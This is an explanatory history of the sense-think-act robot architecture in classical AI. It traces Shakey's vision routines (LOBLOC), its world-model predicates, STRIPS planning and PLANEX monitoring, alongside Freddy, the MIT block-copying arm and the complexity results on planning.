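# The sense-think-act architecture of classical AI robots and why it failed in the physical world

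## Classical AI and its robots

In the sense-think-act architecture, a robot first turns its sensor readings into an internal description of its surroundings, then uses that description to plan its actions, and only then moves. AI laboratories in the United States and Europe built robots on or close to this pattern from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. The best known, Shakey, rolled about a set of rooms at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, finding routes and pushing large blocks. These robots worked, though slowly, in surroundings that researchers had prepared for them. Their builders expected to move on from still rooms to changing ones, but never did so with the early mobile robots. By 1985 some roboticists were looking for a different design.

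### Good old-fashioned AI

Classical AI's robots were built on a view of intelligence that the philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in a 1985 book. Two decades later, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, he described its two ingredients as a large stock of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to think with that knowledge to draw conclusions and make decisions. The idea is old, but it became a research programme in the 1950s, when Alan Turing, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and others came to see the computer as a machine for manipulating symbols of any kind, with arithmetic as one special case. Formal logic is also symbol manipulation under explicit rules, and philosophers since Aristotle had tied logic to reasoning. Haugeland called the approach "old-fashioned" because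 by the mid-1980s many younger scientists were leaving it for connectionism, which uses networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells.

GOFAI is a name for classical, symbolic AI, and Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, warns against treating it as the whole of the field. Its exact content is also disputed. In a review of Haugeland's book, McCarthy (JMC, 1987) objected that GOFAI does not rest on the theory that intelligence is computation. Robot builders need not settle this dispute, since it is enough for them that computation can produce intelligent behaviour.

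A game is the easiest way to see what "manipulating symbols by rules" means. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, uses peg solitaire, in which a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over. The game consists of tokens, a starting position and rules for legal moves. It is self-contained, because nothing outside the board matters. It is perfectly definite, because a peg is either in a hole or not. And a player can settle whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. The game would be the same if it were played with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board. Haugeland calls anything of this sort a formal system, and a computer is a formal system that makes its own moves.

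A robot's surroundings are not as tidy as a board game. A door can be half open, and a fire in the building may matter a lot to what the robot should do. Before the robot can reason with symbols, something has to convert the room into a symbolic description.

Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon stated this view most boldly in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition also requires designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates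 a process that the system can carry out. The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that analysis will show anything with general intelligence to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They judge general intelligence by a human standard. The system's behaviour must suit its ends and adapt to the demands of the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They present this as an empirical claim that could be false.

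A robot's failure to navigate a corridor is only weak evidence against the physical symbol system hypothesis, however. The sufficiency claim is about what some organisation of symbols could achieve, so its defenders can always blame a failure on the wrong organisation or too small a machine. Refuting the necessity claim would require something generally intelligent that was not a symbol system, and no robot of the period came close to that. The robots tested only one way of organising a symbol system and attaching it to a body.

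The scope of designation is also unclear. According to an editor's note in the collection where Haugeland reprinted the lecture, the term as used there covers only relationships inside a computer. Newell and Simon's own wording is less restrictive, since they place the system in a world of objects that includes more than its expressions. On the narrow reading, a symbol such as BOX1 can designate a record in memory, but the hypothesis does not explain how it could designate a box.

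### The cycle and its names

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes what passes between the three stages. Sensing turns raw readings, usually from sonar or a camera, into a world model, which is the robot's stored description of its surroundings. Planning takes the world model and a goal and produces a plan for reaching the goal. Execution takes the plan and generates the actions it prescribes. Information flows only from sensors to model to plan to motors. Gat likens executing a plan to running a computer program, which is easy, and therefore uninteresting, compared with writing one. Any intelligence the robot has is in the planner, and until about 1985 researchers put almost all their effort into planning and world modelling.

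The sense-think-act design has two interfaces, one that turns signals into symbols and one that turns symbols into movement. The first has to turn a grid of brightness values from a camera into a statement such as "the door is open". The second has to turn "go through the door" into a specific number of steps by a pair of motors. Haugeland used the word "interface" as a criticism when he told Pagondiotis that GOFAI treated perception and skilled action as mere interfaces to the symbol system, and therefore as no part of the problem, because nobody had any serious idea how to build them.

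The Shakey team was more optimistic and judged existing vision methods more than adequate for an environment rich enough to tax its control programs. Its 1966 ground rules, which Nilsson (1984) reprints in *Shakey the Robot*, therefore excluded extensive research on visual pattern recognition, although they described perception as probably one of the most important problems in designing such a machine. But Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, that very little usable vision technology turned out to exist, and that the project had to start its own vision effort.

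The cycle has several names. Gat calls it "sense-plan-act". Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who became the design's most prominent critic, adds the world model and calls it "sense-model-plan-act" in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, classifies it under the "hierarchical" paradigm. Cognitive scientists commonly use "sense-think-act". LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control*, which takes that phrase from Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), adds that classical theories emphasise thinking far more than sensing or acting.

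Some writers use these names more loosely. In Runestone Academy's *The Core Paradigms of Robotics*, sense-plan-act is any repeating loop in which a robot observes, decides and moves. Nearly every autonomous robot fits that description, including many built by people who rejected Shakey's approach, so the loose sense doesn't identify a particular design that could fail. In the strict sense, the names refer to a specific design in which a stored model stands between sensing and action, and the planner works on the model. As Brooks puts it, the planner could then ignore the actual world.

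### A room, a box and a door

Take two rooms with a door between them, a robot in one and a box in the other. Shakey's programs stored a scene like this as predicates, logical expressions that each state a property or a relation. Slightly simplified, the scene comes out as four lines:

- INROOM(ROBOT, ROOM1)
- INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2)
- JOINSROOMS(DOOR1, ROOM1, ROOM2)
- DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN)

The word before the bracket is the property or relation, and the words inside are the things it applies to. Together the lines form a very small world model. The full version that Nilsson documents had entries for doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot. Many entries held numbers: positions in feet, angles in degrees, and a radius for each object so that the route-finding program could treat everything as round.

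Logic also allowed statements that are awkward to draw on a map, such as that a box is in one of two rooms, or that an object at one location is not also at another. An experimenter at a teletype could query the model, using a dollar sign for "anything", and get a list of all the objects in a given room.

Suppose the goal is INROOM(BOX1, ROOM1). The planner (in Shakey's case a program called STRIPS) looks for actions whose listed effects lead from the present model to one that contains the goal. It might produce this:

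1. Go through DOOR1 into ROOM2.
2. Go to BOX1.
3. Push BOX1 through DOOR1 into ROOM1.

Each step in that plan is justified by the model. The robot can use the door because, in the model, one line lists the door as connecting the two rooms and another lists it as open. The search itself does not use the camera.

If somebody shuts the door just after the camera has taken its picture, the model still contains the line DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN), and the robot drives into the door. The same happens if the door was shut from the start and the vision program misread the image. Even if the door is open and the model is correct, the wheels can slip a little, so that the robot hits the frame. The planner makes no logical mistake in any of these cases. The three failures look much alike to a bystander, but an outdated model, a misread picture and a slipping wheel need quite different repairs.

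### The robots

Most of the evidence from the period comes from five machines. The dates are those of the projects, except for the MIT arm, which is dated by its best-known demonstration.

- Shakey (SRI, 1966 to 1972) planned routes through several rooms and rearranged large blocks by pushing them.
- Freddy (Edinburgh, mid-1960s to 1981) picked wooden parts out of a jumbled heap and assembled them into a toy car or a toy boat.
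- MIT's block-copying arm (around 1970) built a copy of a structure of simple blocks from a supply of spare ones.
- The Stanford Cart (1970s) drove itself around obstacles with the help of pictures from the television camera it carried.
- Hilare (Toulouse, from the late 1970s) moved through indoor spaces along paths planned in a model built from its own sensor readings.

Brooks groups Shakey, the Cart and Hilare together. All three built two- or three-dimensional models of their surroundings and planned a path inside the model, and all three operated in mostly static settings that people had engineered for them, at least to some degree. But they represented the world in different ways. Shakey's planner worked on statements in logic, whereas the Cart built a geometric map of obstacles. A failure of the Cart may therefore be evidence against building a model before moving, but not necessarily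 against using symbols.

Even Shakey combined logical statements with grid maps. According to Nilsson, the first version, finished in 1969, kept the two side by side. The second, finished in 1971, moved to a single logical model but still attached a grid to each room to mark which parts of the floor the robot had yet to explore. Information also flowed back from execution to planning. As Kuipers and colleagues describe it, the top layer of the software monitored the plan as the robot carried it out and could replan when something went wrong. This complicates any account that blames the failure of classical robots on blind execution, because Shakey is the best-documented robot of the period.

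Freddy fits worst, and it is instructive for that reason. Ambler, Barrow and colleagues (1973), in *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System*, split the job between two programs. The layout program found the parts, recognised them by camera and set them out in standard positions, using internal descriptions of the parts and the table top. The assembly program then put them together by touch alone, following a fixed sequence of instructions with no internal descriptions of the parts at all. The system completed an assembly about nine times in ten, taking an hour or two each time. (The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours for the car and the boat from one mixed heap, and blames the limited computing power available for controlling movement.)

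The layout program, the one with the model, could cope with mistakes and accidents. The assembly program could absorb small errors of position but could not recover from an accident. This is some evidence against the view that internal models alone caused the failures of classical robots, but it is far from decisive, because the layout program also had cameras to check its work, which the assembly program lacked, and both dealt with small rigid parts on a table.

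Later critics disagreed about which part of the design failed. Gat points to planning and world modelling, which proved far harder than expected, and to plans that ran without feedback in an unpredictable environment. Brooks reports that Shakey, the Cart and Hilare spent much of their processing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting, but his remedy was to do without a complete world model. Haugeland thought GOFAI's inability to deal with perception and skilled action was ultimately more telling than the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in the number of facts a reasoner must consider together. Their disagreement leaves open whether the symbolic reasoning in the middle of the cycle, which is usually blamed, was the part that failed.

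## From camera image to logical facts

Before Shakey could plan, a program had to turn the camera's brightness values into statements such as INROOM(BOX1, ROOM1). If the program missed a box, the planner could not take that box into account. By the early 1970s a few laboratories had programs that could produce such statements for plain blocks with flat faces. No program could do it for an ordinary office, so the SRI team simplified the office to suit Shakey.

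### Roberts's program

Later robots started from the method in Roberts's (1963) MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*. The program it described took a photograph of simple solid objects and worked out which shapes the photograph showed and where they stood. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, splits the job into two phases. First the program reduced the photograph to a line drawing by finding short stretches of edge and joining them into longer lines until they formed a complete outline. Then it fitted stored shapes to the drawing. The stored shapes were a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism. The program could rotate each one and stretch it along any of its axes, so the cube could match any brick or plank.

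A single photograph is not enough to determine how far away an object is, since a small block nearby and a large block further off can have the same outline. Roberts's program calculated each object's position in space by combining the image with the geometry of the camera and the assumption that every object rests on something. Shakey's programs later relied on the same assumption.

The second phase needs a good drawing. Raphael reports that in later projects, which used noisy camera pictures, a sharp division between the two phases was neither possible nor particularly desirable. The first version of Shakey still separated them, producing line drawings by Roberts's methods and then identifying the objects in them with a series of simple tests. For example, if a scene can contain only a rectangular or a triangular object, a program can tell which it is by looking for pairs of parallel lines.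 This test is quick, but it will misidentify any other kind of object as one of those two.

### Shakey's sensors

Shakey carried a television camera and an optical range-finder on a head that could pan and tilt. The pictures went by radio to a converter, which turned each one into a grid of 120 by 120 or 240 by 240 points (at most about 0.06 megapixels), with 32 levels of grey. The camera and its transmitter used so much battery power that they normally stayed off, so Shakey worked from occasional still pictures. According to Nilsson, they needed about ten seconds to deliver a picture after a program switched them on.

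The robot sensed touch through seven "cat-whisker" switches and a bar for pushing boxes. These needed almost no interpretation, since a whisker switch is either on or off, but the camera's images were hard to interpret. Contact stopped the wheels automatically unless a program had overridden the reflex.

### Locating a box

The second Shakey never tried to analyse a whole scene. It had six small vision routines, which located the robot, checked whether a path was clear or located an object. Several of them relied on a program called LOBLOC, which took a rough position for an object and worked out an accurate one. Nilsson documents its steps:

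1. LOBLOC pans and tilts the camera so that the object's expected place on the floor is in the centre of the picture. It takes the picture at a resolution of only 60 lines, to save time later.
2. It works out from the world model where the line between wall and floor should run in the picture, and erases everything above that line. This gets rid of baseboards, door jambs and other sources of confusion.
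3. It splits the rest into small patches of constant brightness, then merges neighbouring patches according to how much the brightness changes along their shared boundary. It discards regions smaller than four points.
4. It scores each remaining region on its area, its brightness, the shape of its outline and how low it lies in the picture. The region with the best score becomes the floor.
5. Among the floor's neighbours, it picks the region most likely to be a face of the object, going by area and by distance from the middle of the picture. It picks a second face from the regions that touch both the floor and the first face.
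6. It follows the lower edge of the two faces. The lowest point on this edge is the near corner of the box, and a line-fitting procedure finds a corner on either side.
7. It assumes that the box stands on the floor, so that each corner in the picture corresponds to one point on the floor. It calculates these points and enters the coordinates in the model.

The last step uses simple geometry to find how far away a corner is. The camera head pivoted about 4 feet 1½ inches above the floor. A corner at floor level that appears 30 degrees below the horizontal is therefore about 7 feet away (4.125 / tan 30°), and one that appears 15 degrees below is about 15 feet away. Small errors in the angle matter more at the greater distance. *Research and Applications*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, lists a tilt error of 0.7 degrees in its model of the robot. An error of that size shifts the nearer corner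 by about 2½ inches and the farther one by about 9 inches.

LOBLOC required the object to be in the same room as the robot. The object had to be small enough, and clear enough of other things, for the camera to see at least two and preferably three of its lower corners. The model's value for the robot's position relative to the walls also had to be accurate to within about a foot.

The last condition matters because of step 2. LOBLOC gets the wall-floor line from the model, not the picture, so if the model has the robot in the wrong place, LOBLOC erases the wrong part of the picture. It may leave in a strip of baseboard or cut off part of the box. The camera was meant to correct the model, but LOBLOC can interpret a picture only if the model is already nearly right.

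Another weakness is that step 4 always labels one region as the floor, however bad the picture is, because it scores the regions only against each other.

### The entries in the model

The coordinates went into a model with entries for five classes of thing. These samples come from the model that Raphael and colleagues prepared for their 1971 experiments, in which all distances are in feet:

| Class | Sample entries | Meaning |
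|---|---|---|
| Doors | JOINSROOMS(DPDPCLK RPDP RCLK) | This door joins the computer room and the room with the clock. |
| Wall faces | FACELOC(FNCLK 35.0), BOUNDSROOM(FNCLK RCLK NORTH) | This wall face lies 35 feet along the north-south axis and is the north side of the clock room. |
| Rooms | TYPE(RCLK ROOM) | The clock room is a room. |
| Objects | AT(BOX1 25 22), SHAPE(BOX1 BOX), RADIUS(BOX1 1.5) | Box 1 stands at (25, 22), is box-shaped and fits inside a circle of radius 1.5. |
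| Robot | AT(ROBOT 7 5), DAT(ROBOT 0.1 0.1), THETA(ROBOT -90), DTHETA(ROBOT 1) | The robot is at (7, 5), give or take 0.1 in each direction, and its heading is -90 degrees, give or take 1. |

The starting model had 170 such statements, quite a large number by the standards of earlier problem-solving programs. Very few of them came from the camera. The walls, the doors and the boxes were all in the model before the robot moved. In a familiar room, the robot used its camera mainly to correct its own position and those of the boxes. So although sensing came first in the sense-think-act cycle, people had already written most of the description of the rooms.

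### Staying within a foot

LOBLOC needed the robot's position, which a separate landmark routine supplied. This routine's task was easier because the model listed the doorways and corners it could use. The routine chose one, pointed the camera at its expected location, traced the dark baseboards in the picture and fitted straight lines to them. For a doorway, it took the end of the baseboard nearest the centre of the picture and checked that the gap beyond was wide enough to pass through. It then used the difference between where the landmark should have appeared and where it did appear to correct the estimate of the robot's position and heading.

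In a test 7½ feet from a wall, with a clear view of both sides of a doorway and of two corners, the routine worked very reliably. Its error was 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to the landmark, and 5 degrees in heading. The distance error is therefore 4½ to 9 inches at 7½ feet, which LOBLOC could tolerate, and one to two feet at 20 feet. Nilsson reports that the team attributed the limit on accuracy to the camera's pan and tilt mechanism.

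The heading error causes more trouble once the robot moves. Suppose the routine's latest heading is off by the full 5 degrees, and the robot then rolls 20 feet in a straight line, about the length of the clock room, the largest on the SRI map. The robot ends up 20 × sin 5°, or about 1.75 feet, to one side of where the model places it. LOBLOC could handle an error of about one foot, which the robot exceeds after 11 or 12 feet.

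The errors were random, so sighting a second landmark reduced them, and the software kept a running estimate of how far off the position might be. But after crossing a large room, Shakey had to stop and take another picture before it could rely on LOBLOC, and every picture needed a known landmark in view.

### The prepared rooms

The SRI team had deliberately made the baseboards dark. Nilsson reprints a 1968 description that calls the first Shakey's surroundings "real, but contrived". The team built rectangular blocks and wedges specially and painted them red, grey or white, with no markings or shiny surfaces. They had first used black for the strongest contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. Red looked dark to the television camera and still reflected enough.

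The team also chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect. The walls and floor were pale, and evenly spaced fluorescent ceiling lamps nearly eliminated shadows. In the computer room, the brightest lighting was only 2½ times as strong as the dimmest.

The dark baseboard along the walls was the only marking the team added on purpose. The floor and walls reflected about the same amount of light, so without the baseboard, a program that divides a picture by brightness would have had little to separate them. The baseboard did not always help. Richard Duda's 1970 note on SRI's vision work includes a picture of a corridor in which the merging rules combined the floor and the left-hand wall into a single region.

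The preparations had other gaps too. One routine checked whether a path was clear by looking for changes of brightness in the strip of floor the robot was about to cross. The team was surprised to find that when the camera pointed steeply down, the texture of the supposedly plain tiles set off false alarms. The program could avoid these by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections could still cause errors. The team concluded that some of these problems could be solved only by analyzing the whole scene more thoroughly.

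Duda's note describes how such an analysis might work. It distinguishes 14 types of region, among them floor, wall, door, doorknob, thermostat and clock. A program would score every region in the picture against every type, then search for the combination of compatible neighbouring labels with the highest total score. In one example, a region surrounded by another scores highest as a door, but no label for the surrounding region is compatible with a door, so the program uses the second-highest-scoring label, a sign on a wall. Ten regions would have 14¹⁰ combinations, or about 290 billion, although the search would discard most of them early.

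This design had an advantage over LOBLOC because it kept second and third guesses available until the program had considered the rest of the scene. But Duda had tried it only on invented scenes with invented scores. The team had not yet started writing the programs to measure and score real regions. There was also no obvious way to detect a region that was wrong from the start, such as the combined floor and wall in the corridor picture.

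In the same 1968 report, the team said they thought the most important result of their vision research might be an appreciation of how complex vision could be in the real world. They called their first step towards a general ability to see "very small indeed". The second Shakey was a better robot than the first, but its vision was less ambitious. According to Raphael, the project moved over five years from complex, general picture processing to highly specialised routines that other programs called as needed.

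### Copying blocks at MIT

MIT's robot arm worked with only a small group of blocks, but copying them required more information from the camera image. In *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, Winston describes the blocks as white and flat-faced, mostly bricks and wedges. They could be any size, and some could be partly hidden behind others. Earlier MIT programs had usually started from a finished line drawing, but this system had to make its own from about a million noisy brightness readings. Many attempts failed before Thomas Binford and Arnold Griffith independently wrote usable line-finding programs, and even these rarely found every line in a scene.

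Winston (1971), in *What's What*, outlines the modules behind the demonstration. The main ones formed a natural sequence. The line finder came first, followed by a program that stored the drawing and a module that grouped regions into objects. Other modules worked out which blocks were on top of or in front of others, and each block's position and size. The last module planned and carried out the building. At first the group hoped to run good general modules one after another, with data flowing steadily from brightness values to arm movements, but Winston writes that "we cannot make such a system work". With so many steps, some error was likely even if every module was very good. If each of seven modules were right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, the whole chain would succeed less than half the time.

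MIT's module for grouping regions into objects used a method devised by Adolfo Guzman. Where lines meet at a corner, the shape of the junction is often evidence that two neighbouring regions are faces of the same object. The program joined any two regions with at least two such pieces of evidence. But if the line finder missed the edge between two faces, they became one region, often with a dent in its outline.

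The program that stored the drawing flagged regions with dents. Another program, with the shape of a brick built into it, proposed where the missing line should go. A third then searched that small part of the picture closely for a faint edge. Later stages could therefore send the system back to the picture. Winston called this arrangement "heterarchy" to contrast it with a simple chain of command.

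So a one-way flow of information had already failed at MIT within the sensing stage, before planning was involved. This is evidence against the strict version of sense-think-act, but not against using a model, since MIT's system recovered from its errors by making more use of stored knowledge about blocks. That knowledge also limited the system to scenes made of blocks, because a program can supply the missing edge of a brick only if it has reason to expect a brick.

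### What did not reach the planner

LOBLOC reduced the 3,600 brightness values of a square, 60-line picture to the coordinates of one object. Such a program is meant to discard information, since no planner could search through raw pictures, but what LOBLOC discarded caused problems.

The model kept some uncertainty. It held estimates of error in position and heading, and the path-checking routine could return "unknown" as well as "clear" or "blocked". But the team stored the error estimates in separate statements from the positions, to make planning easier. The model did not record doubt about what an object was. LOBLOC might have chosen between two candidates for the floor by a narrow margin, and the coordinates it wrote down would look the same as if the choice had been obvious. This limitation came from LOBLOC, which wrote a single answer even though the model's logic allowed either-or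 statements.

LOBLOC handled clutter more crudely. It erased whatever appeared above the wall-floor line and dropped the smallest regions. The routine did not apply to a box whose lower corners were hidden behind another box. The route-planning program then treated every object as a circle. These simplifications did little harm in a room that was empty except for three boxes. In Duda's most complicated corridor picture, which showed an office and its sign, the low resolution severely limited what the region analysis could recover.

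Other things were lost because the model had no predicates for them. It represented spaces only as rooms and doors, so a hallway counted as a room and any opening between two rooms as a door that was always open. For movable things, it had predicates for boxes and wedges but not for chairs, cables or people. The SRI team had deliberately left the list of predicates incomplete so they could extend it as their experiments required. Adding a predicate to the model takes only a line of text, but writing a program to determine from a picture whether that predicate is true could take years.

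LOBLOC's documented steps don't include a test of whether an object is a box. If someone left a chair in Shakey's path, the routine would look for two faces and some lower corners, and might well find regions that fit. In a room whose contents were marked as unknown, it would then add the chair to the model as a new object. In any other room, it would give the chair the name of the nearest object already in the model, on the assumption that nothing new could appear there. The chair's coordinates would then replace those of, say, BOX1, and the planner would send the robot to push BOX1 from a spot where BOX1 had never been.

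## Planning the actions and carrying them out

After each of Shakey's actions, a program called PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan could still work. PLANEX could then repeat a step, skip one or send the robot by another route. But it checked the plan against the world model, so it could respond to a change in the rooms only after one of the robot's routines had entered that change in the model.

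The first Shakey had no such checks. According to Raphael, its executive program turned each plan into a series of subroutine calls and ran them in order without any feedback. A long plan, even a correct one, had virtually no chance of success because the slightest error along the way could wreck it. The complaint that classical robots executed their plans blindly therefore applies to the Shakey of 1969, but not to the version the team finished in 1971.

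### Operators

The planning program, STRIPS, worked with operators. An operator describes one of the robot's actions in three parts. The preconditions are what must hold in the model before the action, the delete list gives the statements that the action removes, and the add list gives the ones it puts in. Raphael and colleagues give this operator, GOTHRUDR, for going through door DX from room RX into room RY:

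| Part | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | NEXTTO(ROBOT, DX) | The robot is next to the door. |
| | INROOM(ROBOT, RX) | The robot is in the first room. |
| | JOINSROOMS(DX, RX, RY) | The door joins the two rooms. |
| | UNBLOCKED(DX, RX) | Nothing blocks the door on the near side. |
| | UNBLOCKED(DX, RY) | Nothing blocks the door on the far side. |
| Delete list | AT(ROBOT, any, any) | The robot's old coordinates |
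| | NEXTTO(ROBOT, any) | Whatever the robot was next to |
| | INROOM(ROBOT, any) | The room the robot was in |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, RY) | The robot is in the second room. |
| | NEXTTO(ROBOT, DX) | The robot is next to the door. |

(The original has dollar signs where the table has "any".)

When STRIPS models an action, it changes only the statements that the action is defined to change and keeps the rest. If BOX2 was in the clock room before the robot went through a door, it is still there in the new model. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted this convention in *STRIPS* so that the program would not have to prove after every action that the boxes had stayed put, a difficulty logicians call the frame problem.

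Applying an operator does not move the robot. It only produces a hypothetical model of how things should stand after the action.

### From a sentence to a plan

The test task in the 1971 report starts with the robot in a room called RUNI. BOX2 is in the clock room, RCLK. Between them is RMYS, the "mystery room", whose contents the model lists as unknown. An experimenter types "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". DPDPCLK is the door between the computer room and the clock room. A program called ENGROB translates the sentence into a goal formula:

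BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)

STRIPS first tries to prove this formula from the model. If it has no proof after a set amount of effort, it identifies the statements that the unfinished proof still lacks. These are the "difference" between the model and the goal, and an operator is relevant if its add list would supply one of them. That operator's preconditions then become a new goal, and STRIPS repeats the process. The idea of reducing differences came from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Newell and his colleagues.

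For this task, the reasoning goes backwards from the goal:

1. The operator BLOCK would add the missing formula. It requires the robot and BOX2 to be in the clock room, BOX2 to be pushable, and the door to be clear on that side. Only the robot is in the wrong place.
2. GOTHRUDR would put the robot in the clock room. To use the door DMYSCLK, the robot has to be in the mystery room and next to that door.
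3. GOTO2, which takes the robot to a door or object in its own room, would put it next to DMYSCLK. Another GOTHRUDR would bring it into the mystery room from RUNI, through the door DUNIMYS.
4. A second GOTO2 would put the robot next to DUNIMYS. Its preconditions already hold, because the robot starts in RUNI.

In the order in which the robot carries it out, the plan is:

1. GOTO2(DUNIMYS)
2. GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS, RUNI, RMYS)
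3. GOTO2(DMYSCLK)
4. GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK)
5. BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)

The search goes this smoothly only if STRIPS makes the right choice every time. The clock room has four doors, for example, and each is a possible way in. STRIPS therefore explored a tree of alternatives. Its designers, Fikes and Nilsson, later noted in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that it chose operators by their add lists and ignored their delete lists. As a result, it could choose an operator that supplied one missing statement but removed another that the proof needed.

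STRIPS replaced the specific names in the plan with parameters, which left a general pattern: go to a door, go through it, go to another door, go through that, and block a door with an object. It stored this pattern as a "macro operator", or MACROP, which it could reuse in whole or in part.

Generalising a plan took more than replacing names with parameters. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the example of a plan that pushes two boxes to two different places. If STRIPS later used the general version with the same box in both roles, it would have a plan for putting one box in two places at once. The team fixed this by adding a condition that the result of the first push still holds after the second only if the two boxes are different.

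### The cost of planning

STRIPS could find short plans from scratch, but not longer ones. Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe five problems with plans of 4 to 11 steps. STRIPS searched less and finished sooner when it could reuse stored plans, and the 11-step plan was well beyond its range without them. Another series of eight problems ended with a 19-step plan to fetch three boxes from three rooms and push them together. Some of these plans tested only the planner, because they included opening doors, which the real robot could not do.

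Stored plans help only if new problems resemble old ones, so the team also wanted the planner to start with an outline. It would leave out details that are easy to arrange, such as which way the robot is facing, and fill them in later.

Two later results show that the difficulty was not unique to STRIPS. David Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987) proved that planning is undecidable under certain conditions, which means that no program can correctly determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Chapman's first proof represents a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, as a planning problem. Its operators are much like those of STRIPS, but it needs an infinite starting model to describe the tape. Chapman also proved undecidability for finite starting models, but only with operators whose effects depend on the situation in which the planner applies them.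 Neither proof applies to a fixed list of rooms, doors and boxes with operators whose effects are always the same.

Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) covers the finite case, in which there is a finite list of statements without variables, each either true or false. A program can always find out whether a plan exists, because the number of possible models is finite. But that number doubles with each extra statement, so twenty statements allow about a million models and forty about a trillion.

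Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in this setting, even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. A program can solve such problems without enormous amounts of memory, but on the hardest cases the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Both theorems are about the worst cases a planner could face, and they give a strong reason not to expect a planner that works quickly on everything STRIPS's notation can express. They do not show that Shakey's planning was hopeless, because finding a way through seven rooms is far from a worst case. The difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so a robot without a central model would face it too if it had to solve the same ones. In any case, planning took relatively little of Shakey's computing time.

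### What PLANEX checked

Having STRIPS make a new plan after every step would have solved many execution problems, but Fikes and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. PLANEX instead used information left over from the original planning.

While planning, STRIPS had proved that the preconditions of each step would hold when that step's turn came, and had recorded the statements used in each proof. This record shows which statements must be true at any point in the plan for all the remaining steps to work. The SRI team called each such set of statements a kernel. A person can work out the kernels by hand by starting with the goal and going back through the plan, at each step removing the statements that the step adds and putting in the ones that it needs.

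For the BOX2 plan, the main requirements are:

| Next step | Where the robot must be | Doors that must be clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GOTO2(DUNIMYS) | In RUNI | DUNIMYS, DMYSCLK, DPDPCLK |
| 2. GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS, RUNI, RMYS) | In RUNI, next to DUNIMYS | DUNIMYS, DMYSCLK, DPDPCLK |
| 3. GOTO2(DMYSCLK) | In RMYS | DMYSCLK, DPDPCLK |
| 4. GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK) | In RMYS, next to DMYSCLK | DMYSCLK, DPDPCLK |
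| 5. BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) | In RCLK | DPDPCLK |

At every point, BOX2 must also be pushable and in the clock room. The kernels leave out everything the remaining steps don't depend on, such as which way the robot is facing.

PLANEX stored all the kernels in one triangle table, with a row and a column for each step and a final row for the goal. A step's column lists the statements the step adds, repeating each one in the rows below until a later step deletes it. An extra column on the left holds the statements that were true at the start. The kernel for a step is the rectangle that runs from that step's row down to the bottom of the table, and from the left edge to the previous step's column.

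The rectangles overlap, so PLANEX needed to test each shared statement only once. This saved a lot of time, because each test required searching for a proof.

After every action, PLANEX checked the kernels backwards from the end of the plan. If the goal was already true, it stopped. Otherwise it ran the step belonging to the latest kernel that was true. If an action had failed, this was often the same step again. If a later part of the work was already done, PLANEX skipped ahead. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan, which might need only a step or two to get the robot back to a point where the old plan would work.

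*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a hypothetical run in which a robot has to push three boxes together, but its model has one box in the wrong place, leaves out another and lists a shut door as open. On the way, the robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then discovers that the misplaced box is already next to one of the others, so PLANEX skips the push meant to bring them together. When the robot finds the door shut, STRIPS makes a new plan that goes through a third room.

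### From plan to motors

A step such as GOTO2(DUNIMYS) was too abstract to send to the motors. The robot carried out such steps using a library of intermediate-level actions, which were hand-written routines for skills such as pushing a box. These routines called low-level actions such as TURN, ROLL and PAN, which sent commands to the vehicle.

According to the model's coordinates, the robot starts the BOX2 task facing along the wall that contains the doorway DUNIMYS, and the middle of the doorway is 6.4 feet ahead. The first step is therefore a roll of about that distance. To go through the door, the robot then has to turn left by about 90 degrees and roll again. A routine called BUMBLETHRU handled the doorway. It steered the robot toward a point on the other side and used the cat-whisker switches to feel the way if necessary.

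These routines did some planning without STRIPS. The BLOCK operator did not check whether BOX1 stood between BOX2 and the door. The pushing routine called a route-finder, FINDPATH, which worked back from the destination and tried paths that just touched the circles around obstacles. It chose the route with the fewest straight legs, even if another was shorter, because each leg added computing and execution time.

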